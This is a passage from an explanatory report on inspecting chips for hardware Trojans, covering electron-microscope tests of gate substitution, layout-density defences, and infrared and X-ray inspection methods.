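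The blue team then had to align the layout file with the stitched picture so that each cell's outline fell on the right cell, which Ruhr University Bochum describes as quite a challenge. A picture taken from behind is a mirror image, so someone has to flip it and find the right rotation. The darker filler cells form a pattern that helps with this. Stitching errors had also made the whole picture slightly trapezoidal, so stretching and rotating the layout was not enough. The team used a perspective transformation, which moves the layout's four corners onto the picture's corners and shifts everything in between to fit.

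Small local errors remained even then, and some had to be corrected by hand. According to the instructions for the team's software, emsec's *ChipSuite*, the user should check roughly every fifth picture and record how far the outlines are off, and the program interpolates between those points. The user must also set the brightness thresholds, which come with a joking warning not to spend more than a day on fine-tuning. The program can then cut out each cell as a separate small picture.

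Added gates were easier to detect because a working gate contains several vias, while a filler cell contains essentially none. Wherever the layout has a filler cell, the program reduces noise in the image, keeps only the brightest pixels, and flags the cell if it finds any round spots of the right size with enough contrast around them.

Replaced gates are harder to find, because both the expected cell and the actual one contain vias. The program looks for them with template matching. It takes the first cell with a given label as the template and measures how closely every other cell with that label resembles it. If the layout labels a thousand cells as the same NAND gate and one of them looks different, the program flags that one as suspicious. Some types of cell look so alike that noise hides the difference between them. For those, the program reduces each picture to a mask showing only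 the vias and compares the masks.

The template comes from the chip itself, so the test checks whether cells with the same label look alike, not whether they look like the gate the label stands for. If a type of cell occurs only once on a chip, the program has nothing to compare it with. If an attacker replaced every cell of a rare type with another type, the cells would still match each other. An inspector with access to the cell library could fix this by comparing each template with the library's drawing, and there are few enough types of cell to do that by hand.

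The figures below come from Puschner and colleagues. The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added gates. The three changes it missed were replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
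| False alarms, added gates | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced gates | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

There were 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about nine hours for all four chips. Dirt caused 161 of the alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, and the team expects a clean room to help. An analyst who recognises dust shouldn't dismiss the alarm, because nobody has checked the cell underneath. To check for a mask-level change, the analyst can look at the same spot on another chip.

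The detection rates are uncertain because they rest on so few changes. The team found all 18 replaced gates on the three older chips, but a method that misses 15% of replacements would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 18. At 28 nanometres, the team found three out of six, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%. Moos also placed the changes at random, whereas an attacker would choose the gates that are hardest to tell apart. Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and algorithms would deal with the misses, but Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images in 2026 and traced much of the problem to the cell libraries.

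The test covered only the area with standard cells, since the published layout files leave out the memory arrays and other macros. Nobody planted a change in the wiring either. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that backside imaging will probably reveal gates added in place of fillers, even at 28 nanometres, and will often reveal when one gate has been exchanged for another.

The team released the pictures, the reduced layout files and the software, which may matter as much as the detection rates. The unpacked data take up about 300 gibibytes, and a modern laptop can run the analysis once in under two hours. Only the imaging needs an advanced laboratory. Two states could therefore photograph a chip once, under joint supervision, and then each analyse the pictures at home with software the other side has never handled. The supervision would be essential, since whoever controls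 the microscope could substitute pictures of a different chip.

### How long the microscope takes

An electron microscope builds up its picture one pixel at a time. The beam rests on each point for a short period, called the dwell time, while a detector collects the signal. A longer dwell gives a cleaner picture. If A is the area, p the width of a pixel and t the dwell time, the number of pixels N and the total time T are:

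N = A / p²

T = N × t

One square millimetre contains 10<sup>10</sup> pixels if each is 10 nanometres wide. At a dwell time of 2 microseconds per pixel, the scan takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. With pixels 1 nanometre wide, there are a hundred times as many, 10<sup>12</sup>, and the scan takes 23 days. At one byte per pixel, the data grow from 10 gigabytes to a terabyte.

Not all published estimates for full delayering fit this formula. Engineers have estimated that imaging one layer of a 1 mm² chip from a 14-nanometre process, with 1-nanometre pixels and the same dwell time, would take a little over 29 days and produce 1.25 terabytes of data. That is about a quarter more than the formula gives, and overlap between pictures could account for nearly all of the difference. If each picture overlaps its neighbours by 10% in both directions, only 81% of it is new, so the microscope has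 to record about 23% more pixels.

The companion estimate, for a 130-nanometre process and 25-nanometre pixels, is about 8 hours and 4.9 gigabytes. The formula gives 1.6 billion pixels, which would take 53 minutes to image and 1.6 gigabytes to store. The published figures are also inconsistent with each other, since 4.9 billion pixels at 2 microseconds each would take 2.7 hours. Whatever its source, the error makes old chips look slower to inspect than they are, and so understates how much longer chips with finer features take by comparison. The 14-nanometre layer takes about 87 times as long as the 130-nanometre one by the published figures, but 625 times as long by the formula.

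Real microscopes also need time between pictures, so the formula is best treated as a minimum. Vashistha and colleagues list scanning times for a die 1.5 millimetres square, using pictures 20 micrometres wide and 2,048 pixels across, which makes each pixel just under 10 nanometres. With a dwell time of 3.2 microseconds, they list 21 hours 42 minutes, compared with 21 hours from the formula. With 10 microseconds, they list almost 133 hours, about twice the 66 hours from the formula.

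The imaging times reported by Puschner and colleagues look reasonable by this standard. Imaging the four chips took about 146 hours in total. If nearly all of the 300 gibibytes are images stored at one byte per pixel, the microscope spent about 1.6 microseconds on each pixel, including any pauses.

On their 28-nanometre chip, imaging slightly less than a square millimetre took 36 hours. At that speed, the cell layer of a 25 mm² security chip would take about 39 days, and that of an 800 mm² AI processor nearly three and a half years. A chip made with a newer process would need finer pixels and take longer still. Ease of inspection is therefore a strong argument for putting the security functions on a small separate chip made with an old process.

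To shorten a search for mask-level changes, ten laboratories could each photograph a different region of a different chip at the same time. Software that copes with noisy pictures lets the microscope spend less time on each pixel. In full delayering, the upper layers take much less time than the lower ones because their wires are wider. If the wires in a layer are four times as wide, the pixels can be too, and the scan takes a sixteenth of the time. Most of the imaging time therefore goes on the transistors and the lowest few metal layers.

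IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, set up a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) to image all the layers in a square centimetre of an advanced chip within 25 days. A microscope with one beam, spending 2 microseconds on each 1-nanometre pixel, would take more than six years to scan a single layer of that size. Some microscopes scan with many beams at once, which cuts the time roughly in proportion, but even a commercial model with 91 beams would take the full 25 days to scan that one layer.

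## Which alterations can a microscope miss, and can the design expose them?

A faster microscope does not help if an altered cell looks the same as the correct one. The blue team in the 2023 test missed three exchanged gates on the 28-nanometre chip, perhaps because the pictures were noisy or because some gates in that chip's library look alike. Better pictures of the same kind would help much only if noise was the cause. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the published pictures to distinguish between the two explanations.

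### Similar cells or noisy pictures?

Dorschel and colleagues compared types of cell instead of individual cells. A chip usually contains many copies of each type, and although the noise differs from picture to picture, the vias are always in the same places. The researchers took 50 random copies of each type, used software to locate the vias, and shifted the copies until as many vias as possible lined up. They kept a via in the type's reference pattern only if it appeared in most of the copies.

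This removes nearly all the noise. If the software has only an 80% chance of finding a certain via in each picture, and its errors are independent, the chance that it fails to find the via in a majority of 50 pictures is about two in a million. The vote is less reliable for rare cells, some of which occur only once or twice on a chip, so a person has to check those by eye.

A simple brightness threshold was enough to find the vias on the three older chips, but not on the 28-nanometre chip. For that chip, the researchers used a slower method that treats each picture as a landscape in which bright pixels are high ground. The software floods the landscape and gradually lowers the water. Vias emerge early as islands and stay separate for a long time, whereas specks of noise soon merge with the land around them. The 28-nanometre chip took 20 hours on a laptop, while each older chip took one to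 two and a half hours.

To compare two types of cell, the software lays one pattern over the other. It counts two vias as a match if they are less than half the chip's minimum feature spacing apart. If M is the number of matched pairs and U is the number of vias without a partner, the similarity score is:

S = M / (M + U)

A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means nothing matches. In one example, two versions of an OR gate have 12 matched pairs and four unmatched vias, which gives 12/16, or 0.75. Dorschel and colleagues scored only pairs of cells with equal width, because a cell of another width would not fit the same slot. They also left out pairs of cells with the same function, because swapping them would not change the logic.

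The table compares their results with those of the 2023 test. The third row is the sum of the counts they give for each type of cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of two cell types | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cells on the chip belonging to those pairs | 8,298 | 0 | 31 | 9,631 |
| Exchanged gates found, 2023 method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
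| Exchanged gates found, new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, new method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The cells in the 28-nanometre library remain more alike even after averaging has removed the noise. Better images would help distinguish pairs that differ slightly, but not pairs with identical via patterns. In nearly all the look-alike pairs, the cells are logical opposites, so one outputs 1 whenever the other outputs 0. The swaps that defeated the privilege check in Ibex were between such opposites.

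Average similarity is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker needs only one pair of gates that look alike. The 90-nanometre library has the lowest average similarity of the four, but its one identical pair is made up of two common gates that account for nearly 2% of the cells on the chip. The identical pair at 40 nanometres accounts for only 31 cells, few enough for an analyst to check each one another way.

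### A better test, with limits

Dorschel and colleagues also changed the rule for flagging a cell. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it looked unlike others with the same label. The new software flags it only if another type of cell matches the image clearly better. A speck of dust that resembles a via usually lowers the match with every type by about the same amount, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm.

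The new method found all 24 exchanged gates, including the three that the blue team had missed. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the method can find every exchange. The planted changes were random and evidently did not include an identical pair. Finding 24 out of 24 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. The test also wasn't blind in the way the original was, because the 2023 results were already public and Thorben Moos, who had planted the changes, was a co-author of the new study.

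At 65 nanometres, the new method produced more than 5,000 false alarms, because bright flaws in the pictures looked like vias. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need more than 80 hours. The older method copes better with these pictures because it also uses the shapes of the grey trenches around the transistors, so the researchers recommend using the two together. (Their summary credits the new method with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their detailed figures show this for only two.)

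A harder test used the ten most similar pairs of cell types in each library. For every cell of those types, the researchers checked whether the software would detect the exchange if the layout labelled the cell as the other type in its pair. At 90 nanometres, the software missed almost no exchanges except in the identical pair. At 28 nanometres, it missed a large share in the five identical pairs and far fewer in the other five. At 65 nanometres, where no two patterns are identical, it still missed about half the exchanges in two pairs and up to about a fifth in the others. Image quality therefore matters too, although it is not the main reason for the missed exchanges at 28 nanometres.

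The study covers only electron-microscope images taken from the back of the chip. It includes one library for each generation, and the prediction that still finer processes will be worse extrapolates from a single 28-nanometre library. It also leaves out attackers who can redraw a cell and could give a false gate whatever pattern of vias the inspector expects.

Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would distinguish some of the look-alikes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect little benefit for the closest pairs, whose contacts are in the same places. Examining more chips would not help, because an exchange made at the mask level would be equally hard to detect on every chip.

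### Changes outside the cell pictures

In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues warned that an attacker could build a Trojan by altering only a chip's doping, which leaves the visible shapes unchanged. Ordinary images miss this change, but some forms of electron imaging reveal it, as Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2014. Dorschel and colleagues expect that taking uniformly good images of this kind across a whole die would be costly and difficult.

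A laboratory could reserve such imaging for cells it cannot identify confidently from ordinary images. On the 28-nanometre chip, it would then examine about 9,600 cells instead of nearly 1.5 million. This might distinguish some of the look-alikes, but it would miss doping changes elsewhere on the chip.

A microscope may also miss very small additions. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) discusses an analogue Trojan called A2 that adds only two cells, a capacitor and a logic gate. The 2023 blue team found all 16 added gates, so a microscope has a reasonable chance of revealing A2's gate. The capacitor may be harder to notice because some ordinary filler cells are also capacitors. The 2023 test did not include an addition of this kind.

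Full delayering reveals changes in the upper wiring, but it may miss altered process settings, because a factory could change how it treats the wafer without changing the layout file. An inspector would then have no wrong shape to look for. Dorschel and colleagues leave such attacks out of their study, arguing that they often require noticeable departures from normal practice or the cooperation of more people.

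### Leaving look-alikes out of the design

The designer can avoid some of these problems before manufacture. The simplest measure is to tell the synthesis software not to use look-alike cells. It must exclude both cells in each pair, because if the design still contained one, an attacker could replace it with the other.

The attacker can still take the banned cells from the factory's library, but those cells will no longer match any cell in the layout. Suppose the access-check circuit uses an inverter whose vias look unlike those of any buffer. Replacing it with a buffer would still make the circuit give the wrong answers, but the swap would now be visible in the microscope images.

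Dorschel and colleagues tried this on Ibex with the 28-nanometre library. The five identical pairs involve nine types of cell, because one type appears in two pairs. Each type comes in eight variants, so the researchers banned 72 cells in all. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power consumption rose by 0.022%. These changes are so small that designers of security chips have little reason not to ban the cells.

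However, the ban did not cover nearly identical pairs. The next five pairs in that library all score 0.99, and the tenth differs by a single via. The new software usually tells such pairs apart, but one badly photographed via could hide an exchange. A stricter ban would leave more room for error and presumably cost more, though the researchers give no figures for that.

If the design is public, outsiders can check that it contains no banned cells by listing the cells in the layout file. They can also work out which cells to ban without photographing a chip, as long as the process design kit gives the positions of the vias. If the kit is confidential, they would need either access under an agreement or a sample chip to photograph.

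Factories could solve the problem by giving every type of cell its own pattern of vias. Dorschel and colleagues call for this as a minimum rule in future libraries. It seems achievable, since a separate study they mention found many similar cells in a 55-nanometre library but no identical patterns.

Designers could also add optical markers to make an intact chip easier to inspect from behind. Dorschel and colleagues cite one proposal to build tiny structures into the cells so that each type looks different under near-infrared light, and another to add features to the filler cells that improve contrast. If an attacker swaps whole library cells, each cell carries its own marker with it, so an inspector can see the swap. But the factory makes both the markers and the transistors, so a malicious factory could put the expected marker on the wrong gate.

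### Measuring the room for extra gates

Banning look-alikes doesn't stop an attacker from adding gates in empty space, but designers can try to leave less of it. A layout's cells sit in rows divided into small slots called placement sites, and normally fill only 60–70% of them.

Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, propose three measures of how much opportunity a layout leaves:

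- **Trigger Space** counts the groups of adjoining free sites by size. It treats filler cells as free space, because removing one does not change the chip's logic.
- **Net Blockage** is the share of the surroundings of security-critical wires that other wires or components already occupy.
- **Route Distance** is the distance from free space to an accessible part of a critical wire, compared with the length of other wires on the chip. A connection that is too long may be too slow to work.

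Net Blockage combines two percentages. If B<sub>same</sub> is the blockage on a wire's own layer and B<sub>adjacent</sub> is the blockage on the layers above and below, the total is:

B = (2/3) × B<sub>same</sub> + (1/3) × B<sub>adjacent</sub>

The weights come from a wire's six sides, four of which face its own layer. If other components block 90% of the surroundings on that layer and 60% above and below, the total is 80%.

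Trippel and colleagues produced 60 layouts of an open processor with different densities, clock speeds and signal timings. Denser layouts had fewer large gaps, but some remained even at the highest density, 90%. No setting was enough by itself. The researchers also tested a published defence that fills the sites nearest to critical logic first. It reduced the opportunities for alteration but left gaps near the edges of the layouts. Some of the defences they examined made little difference, and even the effective ones left tens to thousands of combinations of free space and accessible wire.

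These measures can help compare two versions of a design, but they do not prove that an attack would succeed or fail, since a real attacker may move existing cells to make room. *TroLLoc* (2024) therefore argues that researchers should test a defence by trying to insert Trojans into the layout, not only by estimating how vulnerable it is.

### Twenty-three defenders and three attackers

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of this kind, a contest in which fourteen teams registered to defend the layouts of six encryption circuits. Four of them, with 23 designers in total, got through the qualifying round. They put in an estimated 3,240 hours. A red team of three specialists spent about 1,080 hours preparing 36 Trojans and trying to fit them into the defended layouts.

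The contest used an academic process kit that imitates a 7-nanometre factory process. Defended layouts had to work at the required speed and meet all the manufacturing rules. Neither side could use fillers or spare cells, because it would have been too easy for defenders to plug gaps with them and for attackers to remove them. The attackers knew which registers held sensitive data.

The defending teams made the layouts denser. The original layouts filled between 53% and 84% of their sites, depending on the circuit, and the densest defended versions filled between 88% and 95%. The teams usually did this without making the chips slower or larger, but no team eliminated all the free sites or all the free wiring space in any circuit.

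The contest counted any group of 20 or more adjoining free sites as an exploitable region. The winning team removed every such region from a circuit called CAST, which initially had very large gaps even though more than half its area was in use. The red team still fitted a Trojan into the defended layout without breaking any manufacturing rules. A layout with no exploitable regions by this measure can therefore still be unsafe.

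After the contest, Knechtel and colleagues tried all 36 Trojans on the layouts of each of the three best teams, for a total of 108 attempts. If only layouts free of violations count as successes, the red team's original software succeeded once and an improved version succeeded 18 times (17%). The improved version's other 90 layouts broke manufacturing rules, so a factory probably could not have made them without repairs.

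Knechtel and colleagues also give a much higher success rate of 84%. They tried to repair some of the 90 failed layouts by hand and estimated that about 81% of the 90 could be fixed. That would add about 73 successes to the original 18, for a total of 91 out of 108. The 84% is a reasonable warning about what a patient attacker could do, but it includes those 73 estimated successes, which are not finished layouts.

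The red team did not have to hide its changes from a microscope, and nobody manufactured the chips. Its most successful methods moved or resized existing cells to make room, so an attacker may have to disturb more of the layout in a tightly packed chip, which would give an inspector more differences to find. Some shifts may be too small to notice, though, and nobody seems to have measured how many a microscope would catch. That measurement would be useful because a dense layout could be worth using even if it only makes tampering more visible.

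### Denser layouts since the contest

Later work has reduced the overhead of dense layouts. In *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025) start with a compact layout and look for groups of 20 or more adjoining free sites. Their software shifts nearby cells sideways into each gap, or moves them up or down a row if sideways shifts stop helping, until no group of that size remains.

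The tests used twelve circuits from an earlier contest and a 45-nanometre academic library. The finished layouts filled about 94–98% of their sites and contained no exploitable regions. The most difficult circuit had five such regions before the software removed them by moving only 58 cells. A combined score for power, speed, area and manufacturing problems worsened by 0.13% on average. The method also worked on an array of 64 small processors with 360,000 cells.

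Eslami and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier approaches and list notable limitations for all seven but none for their own. But they measured only the free space and did not try to insert a Trojan. The contest had already shown that removing every region of 20 sites may not be enough, since an attacker can use smaller gaps or move cells. *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) makes a related objection to an earlier defence that redistributes free space, arguing that an attacker can simply move the space back.

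Some schemes, such as *TroLLoc*, combine a dense layout with logic locking, which adds gates that let the chip work properly only with a secret key. Eslami and colleagues say such schemes need tamper-proof memory for the key, which adds cost and complexity. Two rival states would also have to agree on who holds the key.

### Guard wires and testable filler

An added Trojan usually has to connect to a security-critical wire, so designers can protect those wires instead of filling the whole chip. In *T-TER*, Trippel and colleagues surround them with guard wires that leave an attacker nowhere to connect. A tester can detect a moved or shortened guard wire by sending an electrical pulse down it and measuring the reflections. The researchers report an overhead of about 1%, and their layout-assessment software indicates that the method defeats even the two-cell A2 Trojan.

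The designer has to know which wires to guard, and guarding a wire does not stop an attacker from swapping the gate that drives it. Trippel and colleagues did not address such swaps in 2019 because they knew of no example that was both stealthy and controllable. The look-alike cells cast some doubt on that assumption, although the swaps in Ibex had no hidden trigger and were always active.

Another defence is to fill the gaps with working gates, connected to form a circuit that can test itself. Removing some of those gates should make the test fail. Unlike dissection, this test can cover every chip in a lot.

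Filling all the gaps is difficult because the extra gates need their own wiring. Trippel and colleagues consider complete filling infeasible because real layouts need free space for their wires. Filling only the areas near critical logic is easier but leaves gaps elsewhere. *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* adds that the test is fully effective only if it covers all of the added logic, which is hard to achieve, and that the number of extra inputs grows with the amount of filling.

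Testable filler would also make added gates harder to find with a microscope. The 2023 software found them easily because ordinary fillers contain almost no vias. If working gates filled the gaps instead, an attacker's gate would replace one of them, and the inspector could find it only if the two looked different. A designer who uses testable filler should therefore build it from cells that don't look like any others in the library.

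## Can the chip that will be used be inspected without destroying it?

Delayering destroys the chip, and in a mixed lot the chip in the finished device may differ from the one the laboratory took apart. To check the chip that will be used, an inspector has to see through the silicon. Infrared imaging can do this in about an hour, with the chip already on its circuit board, but it shows little detail smaller than a micrometre. X-rays can show details of a few nanometres, but researchers have so far made the sharpest X-ray images from fragments cut out of chips, and the radiation may ruin a chip.

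### Photographing a chip through its back

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent as the wavelength rises from 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. An inspector can therefore shine an infrared lamp on the back of a chip and photograph the reflection, as Huang explains in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023). The light passes through the silicon, bounces off the metal closest to the transistors and returns to the camera. Areas with a lot of metal look bright, and areas packed with transistors look dark.

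The camera's sensor is also made of silicon, so it loses sensitivity at the wavelengths where the chip becomes transparent. The method works because the sensor can still detect a little of the light that passes through the chip. At 1,000 nanometres, a sensor keeps perhaps a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. Huang multiplies these to get a hundredfold loss of signal. The reflected light crosses the silicon twice, so the loss at that wavelength is probably nearer a thousandfold, but silicon absorbs much less at slightly longer wavelengths. A brighter lamp and an exposure of a few seconds make up for the remaining loss. The main change to an ordinary digital camera is removing the filter that blocks infrared light.

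In the blog version, *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang recommends a lamp with a wavelength of 1,050 to 1,070 nanometres. At shorter wavelengths, glare from the chip's outer surface obscures the circuits, and above 1,100 nanometres the camera detects too little light.

### The finest visible detail

Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small blur. This effect, diffraction, sets the size of the finest detail that a microscope can separate. If λ is the wavelength and NA is the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects, the smallest detail is about:

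d = λ / (2 × NA)

Huang's automated system uses a lens with tenfold magnification. Ordinary lenses of that power have apertures such as 0.45, in a microscope listed in UT Southwestern's *Microscope overview*, or 0.3, in one listed in NUS's *CBIS LM Core*. For light of 1,050 nanometres, an aperture of 0.45 gives:

d = 1,050 / (2 × 0.45) ≈ 1,170 nanometres

With a numerical aperture of 0.3, the resolution limit is 1.75 micrometres. Huang's sharpest early pictures had pixels 1.13 micrometres wide, which he says is about the limit for his lamp. A typical logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the parts inside it are far too small to see and neighbouring gates blur together.

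A lens in air cannot have an aperture above 1, which puts the limit at 525 nanometres. Light travels about 3.5 times more slowly in silicon than in air, so a silicon lens pressed against the chip could raise the maximum aperture to about 3.5 and lower the limit to 150 nanometres. A reader of bunniestudios, Huang's blog, passed on an estimate that such a lens, combined with a scanning technique called confocal imaging, might resolve 50 to 65 nanometres. This looks optimistic, since confocal imaging normally improves on the formula by less than half. Huang likes the idea but doesn't know how hard the lens would be to make.

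Changing the direction of the light is easier. Structures too small to see still affect how much light the chip reflects at each angle. In *Designing The Light Source for IRIS*, Huang describes a lamp that circles the lens and tilts up and down while the camera takes pictures. The changes in brightness help identify the types of cell in the picture. They do not reveal the shapes of the tiny structures, but an inspector could compare them with the same measurements from a trusted chip.

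### Counting gates

Huang's machine needs only the positions of three corners of the chip to focus on and photograph the whole area, and each picture takes less than ten seconds. According to bunnie's *IRIS*, slides that Huang presented under his nickname at a hacker conference, stitching about 200 pictures together takes another 10 to 15 minutes and some manual tidying. Even a chip that needs 200 pictures therefore takes less than an hour, whereas Puschner and colleagues' electron microscope needed a day or two for each chip.

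On a 130-nanometre chip, each cell appears in the picture as a fuzzy blob. Huang laid the design files over the picture and found that flip-flops (one-bit storage elements), fillers and several kinds of gate looked different from one another. He thinks an inspector has a reasonable chance of counting all the gates on such a chip. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate may be only a few pixels across. Huang estimates that an inspector can still rule out any hidden addition larger than the equivalent of a couple of dozen flip-flops. His example shows most of one small processor core, so the uncertainty for an entire chip could be several times larger.

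These are an expert's estimates from looking at pictures. Huang does not report a blind test with planted changes like the one Puschner and colleagues ran on electron microscope images, so his method has no reported false-negative rate to compare with theirs. When he gave the talk, he was still trying to train a neural network to count gates and output a margin of error.

Infrared images are most convincing as a check against crude substitution. Huang opened several microSD cards labelled as the same product from the same brand and found very different chips inside. An infrared image would reveal such a swap immediately. It would also reveal a small processor and several kilobytes of memory added to a network chip to record traffic, because blocks of that size are easy to see.

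Smaller changes are harder to detect. Huang imagines a change that lets a memory request made in a certain unusual way skip the processor's usual protection checks, which would take about ten to a hundred extra cells. He considers this "probably detectable", because design software would rearrange the neighbouring cells to fit the new ones in. But a careful attacker could force the rest of the layout to stay in place and choose cells that keep the image much the same. Such a chip might run with less timing margin or use slightly more power, but a photograph would not show either.

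### A sabotaged cipher with an unchanged picture

Another of Huang's examples would be completely invisible to the camera. AES-256, a standard cipher, scrambles data in 14 rounds. To save space, a designer can build the circuit for one round and send the data through it repeatedly. At each step, a selector controls whether the circuit loads new data, runs another round or holds the finished result. In Huang's example, the attacker ties some of the selector's control wires together so that only two of the rounds affect the output.

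The sabotaged chip would take as long as a sound one, use about the same power and correctly decrypt anything it had encrypted. Its output would still look random but be much easier to break. The attacker might need to change only a few vias, without moving any cells. A tester who could load a known key would notice the wrong output. But if the key never leaves the chip, someone would have to analyse the encrypted data to find the fault.

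The same limitation applies to any change made only in the middle and upper metal layers. Many commercial chips contain spare gates that let the manufacturer repair a mistake by changing only the wiring, and an attacker could connect these gates without adding new ones. Infrared pictures don't show changes in doping either. Huang therefore wants to pair the pictures with electrical tests, run through the scan chains, to check the wiring that the pictures don't show.

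### Chips that can be photographed

Only a chip with a bare back is suitable, which rules out the common packages that surround the silicon with black plastic. Wafer-level packages, common in phones, are suitable because they are little more than the silicon with solder balls on its front. Flip-chip packages, in which the die lies face down, are also suitable. In either case, the manufacturer must leave off the paint or film that some products have on the back.

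The chip's surface finish greatly affects how clearly the circuits show. Factories usually thin a wafer by grinding its back, which leaves fine ridges that can run at any angle to the wiring. The ridges reflect the lamp as bright streaks that hide the circuits. When Huang's lamp could move only in steps, he sometimes spent half an hour nudging a chip with tweezers to find an angle that worked. A mirror polish removes the problem. Polishing is routine, but factories do it only when a customer asks. Huang's 130-nanometre chip was polished and his 22-nanometre chip was not, so comparing them exaggerates how much detail is lost on the newer process.

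The silicon itself can also obstruct inspection. Intel builds its chips on heavily doped silicon, which scatters much more infrared light than the lightly doped kind that TSMC uses. Light of 1,200 nanometres helps with some of these chips. Infrared light can't get through if metal covers the back, as it does in the newest processors that receive power from behind. X-rays are the only reliable way Huang knows to check such a processor, which is another reason to keep its secret keys on a separate chip.

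A designer could also make the cells themselves easier to see. Adam Joseph pointed out in a comment on Huang's blog that a designer can draw nearly everything in a 180-nanometre chip at twice the normal size. The chip would be slower, but infrared pictures would show its gates clearly. Huang replied that an attacker could still add normal-sized gates, since the factory can print them. Joseph then proposed filling all unused areas of the lowest metal layer with a fixed pattern, so that the attacker's gates would have nowhere to connect and an inspector could look for breaks in the pattern. Nobody seems to have built such a chip.

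### Counting the memory in Baochip-1x

Memory is well suited to infrared inspection because it consists of large, regular blocks. It's also a good place to hide things. Before a computer starts work, security software may erase or check its memory to make sure it contains no foreign code, but this misses any memory the software's developers don't know about. In May 2026, Huang used Baochip-1x to show how a photograph can reveal whether a chip has such extra memory.

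*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* explains that an attacker could add a few kilobytes of memory to a chip like this one without changing its size. The extra power consumption would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between chips. The attacker could also keep the memory switched off until a program wrote a secret sequence of words to a certain register, so a search through every address would not find it.

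The inspector begins by counting the blocks of SRAM, the fast working memory built into a chip. Even the smallest block is much larger than the finest detail in an infrared picture, so a basic home microscope is enough. The blocks are easier to find because modern factories require all memory blocks on a chip to face the same way. The count must match the source code, which is public even though the layout is not, and on Baochip-1x it does.

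Next, the inspector reads the width of each block. One block is part of the processor's data cache, and its size in the source code is 1,024 words of 32 bits. In the picture, a central strip contains the circuits that select an address, and four dark rectangles on each side of it hold the stored bits. The circuits that read and write the columns run along the bottom edge. Each of these circuits serves four columns of storage cells, so it is wide enough to see. Huang counts 16 on each side, for a total of 32 bits, which matches the source code. In a more compact type of block, he can only just make out these circuits.

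The rows are too fine to see, so the inspector has to infer them. If the block holds 1,024 words and there are four rectangles on each side, each rectangle must cover 256 words. Every row holds four words, so there must be 64 rows:

4 rectangles × 64 rows × 4 words = 1,024 words

The picture supports this only indirectly. The block has the right width and general structure, and the source code lists no other memory that fits better.

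An attacker who wants more storage therefore has few places to put it. An extra block would be obvious, as would an extra column with its read and write circuits. An extra row across both sides of the data cache block would add four words, or 16 bytes, which is just enough for a 128-bit key.

Whether the extra row would be visible depends on who adds it. Someone who alters the design files but has to use the factory's approved memory blocks would have trouble hiding it. Ten address bits select exactly 1,024 words, so even one more row needs an eleventh bit, and the selection circuits would grow noticeably. Someone inside the factory could redraw the block by hand and squeeze the row in. Huang's estimates of the chance of detection are guesses, and they don't quite agree. He calls detection in the insider's case "a coin toss", but he also says that infrared would definitely reveal the row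 on an older process and probably would at 22 nanometres.

Huang concludes that inspection limits the memory an attacker could hide to a few dozen bytes at most, down from several kilobytes. He acknowledges that this does not rule out every attack, which he finds somewhat unsatisfying. But a few dozen bytes are not much use without logic to conceal the extra row and copy a key into it at the right moment, and that logic would have to fit within the uncertainty of the gate count. If a block looks suspicious, an inspector can measure it more precisely with a laser or destroy the chip to examine it under an electron microscope.

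### X-ray pictures without a lens

Airport-style X-rays show the outline of a die and the wires that connect it to its package, but hardly anything of the circuits. Researchers get much finer images with X-ray ptychography. A computer reconstructs the image from the way the chip scatters the beam, so the resolution does not depend on the lens.

EPFL's *X-ray world record* describes the procedure. The researchers aim a narrow X-ray beam at the sample and move the sample in small steps so that the beam hits every point on a grid. At each point, a detector behind the sample records a pattern of scattered X-rays. The points are closer together than the beam is wide, so each part of the sample contributes to several patterns. A program then searches for the one image that would have produced all of them. The researchers turn the sample and repeat the scan from many angles, and a computer combines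 the results into a three-dimensional picture, as in a hospital CT scan.

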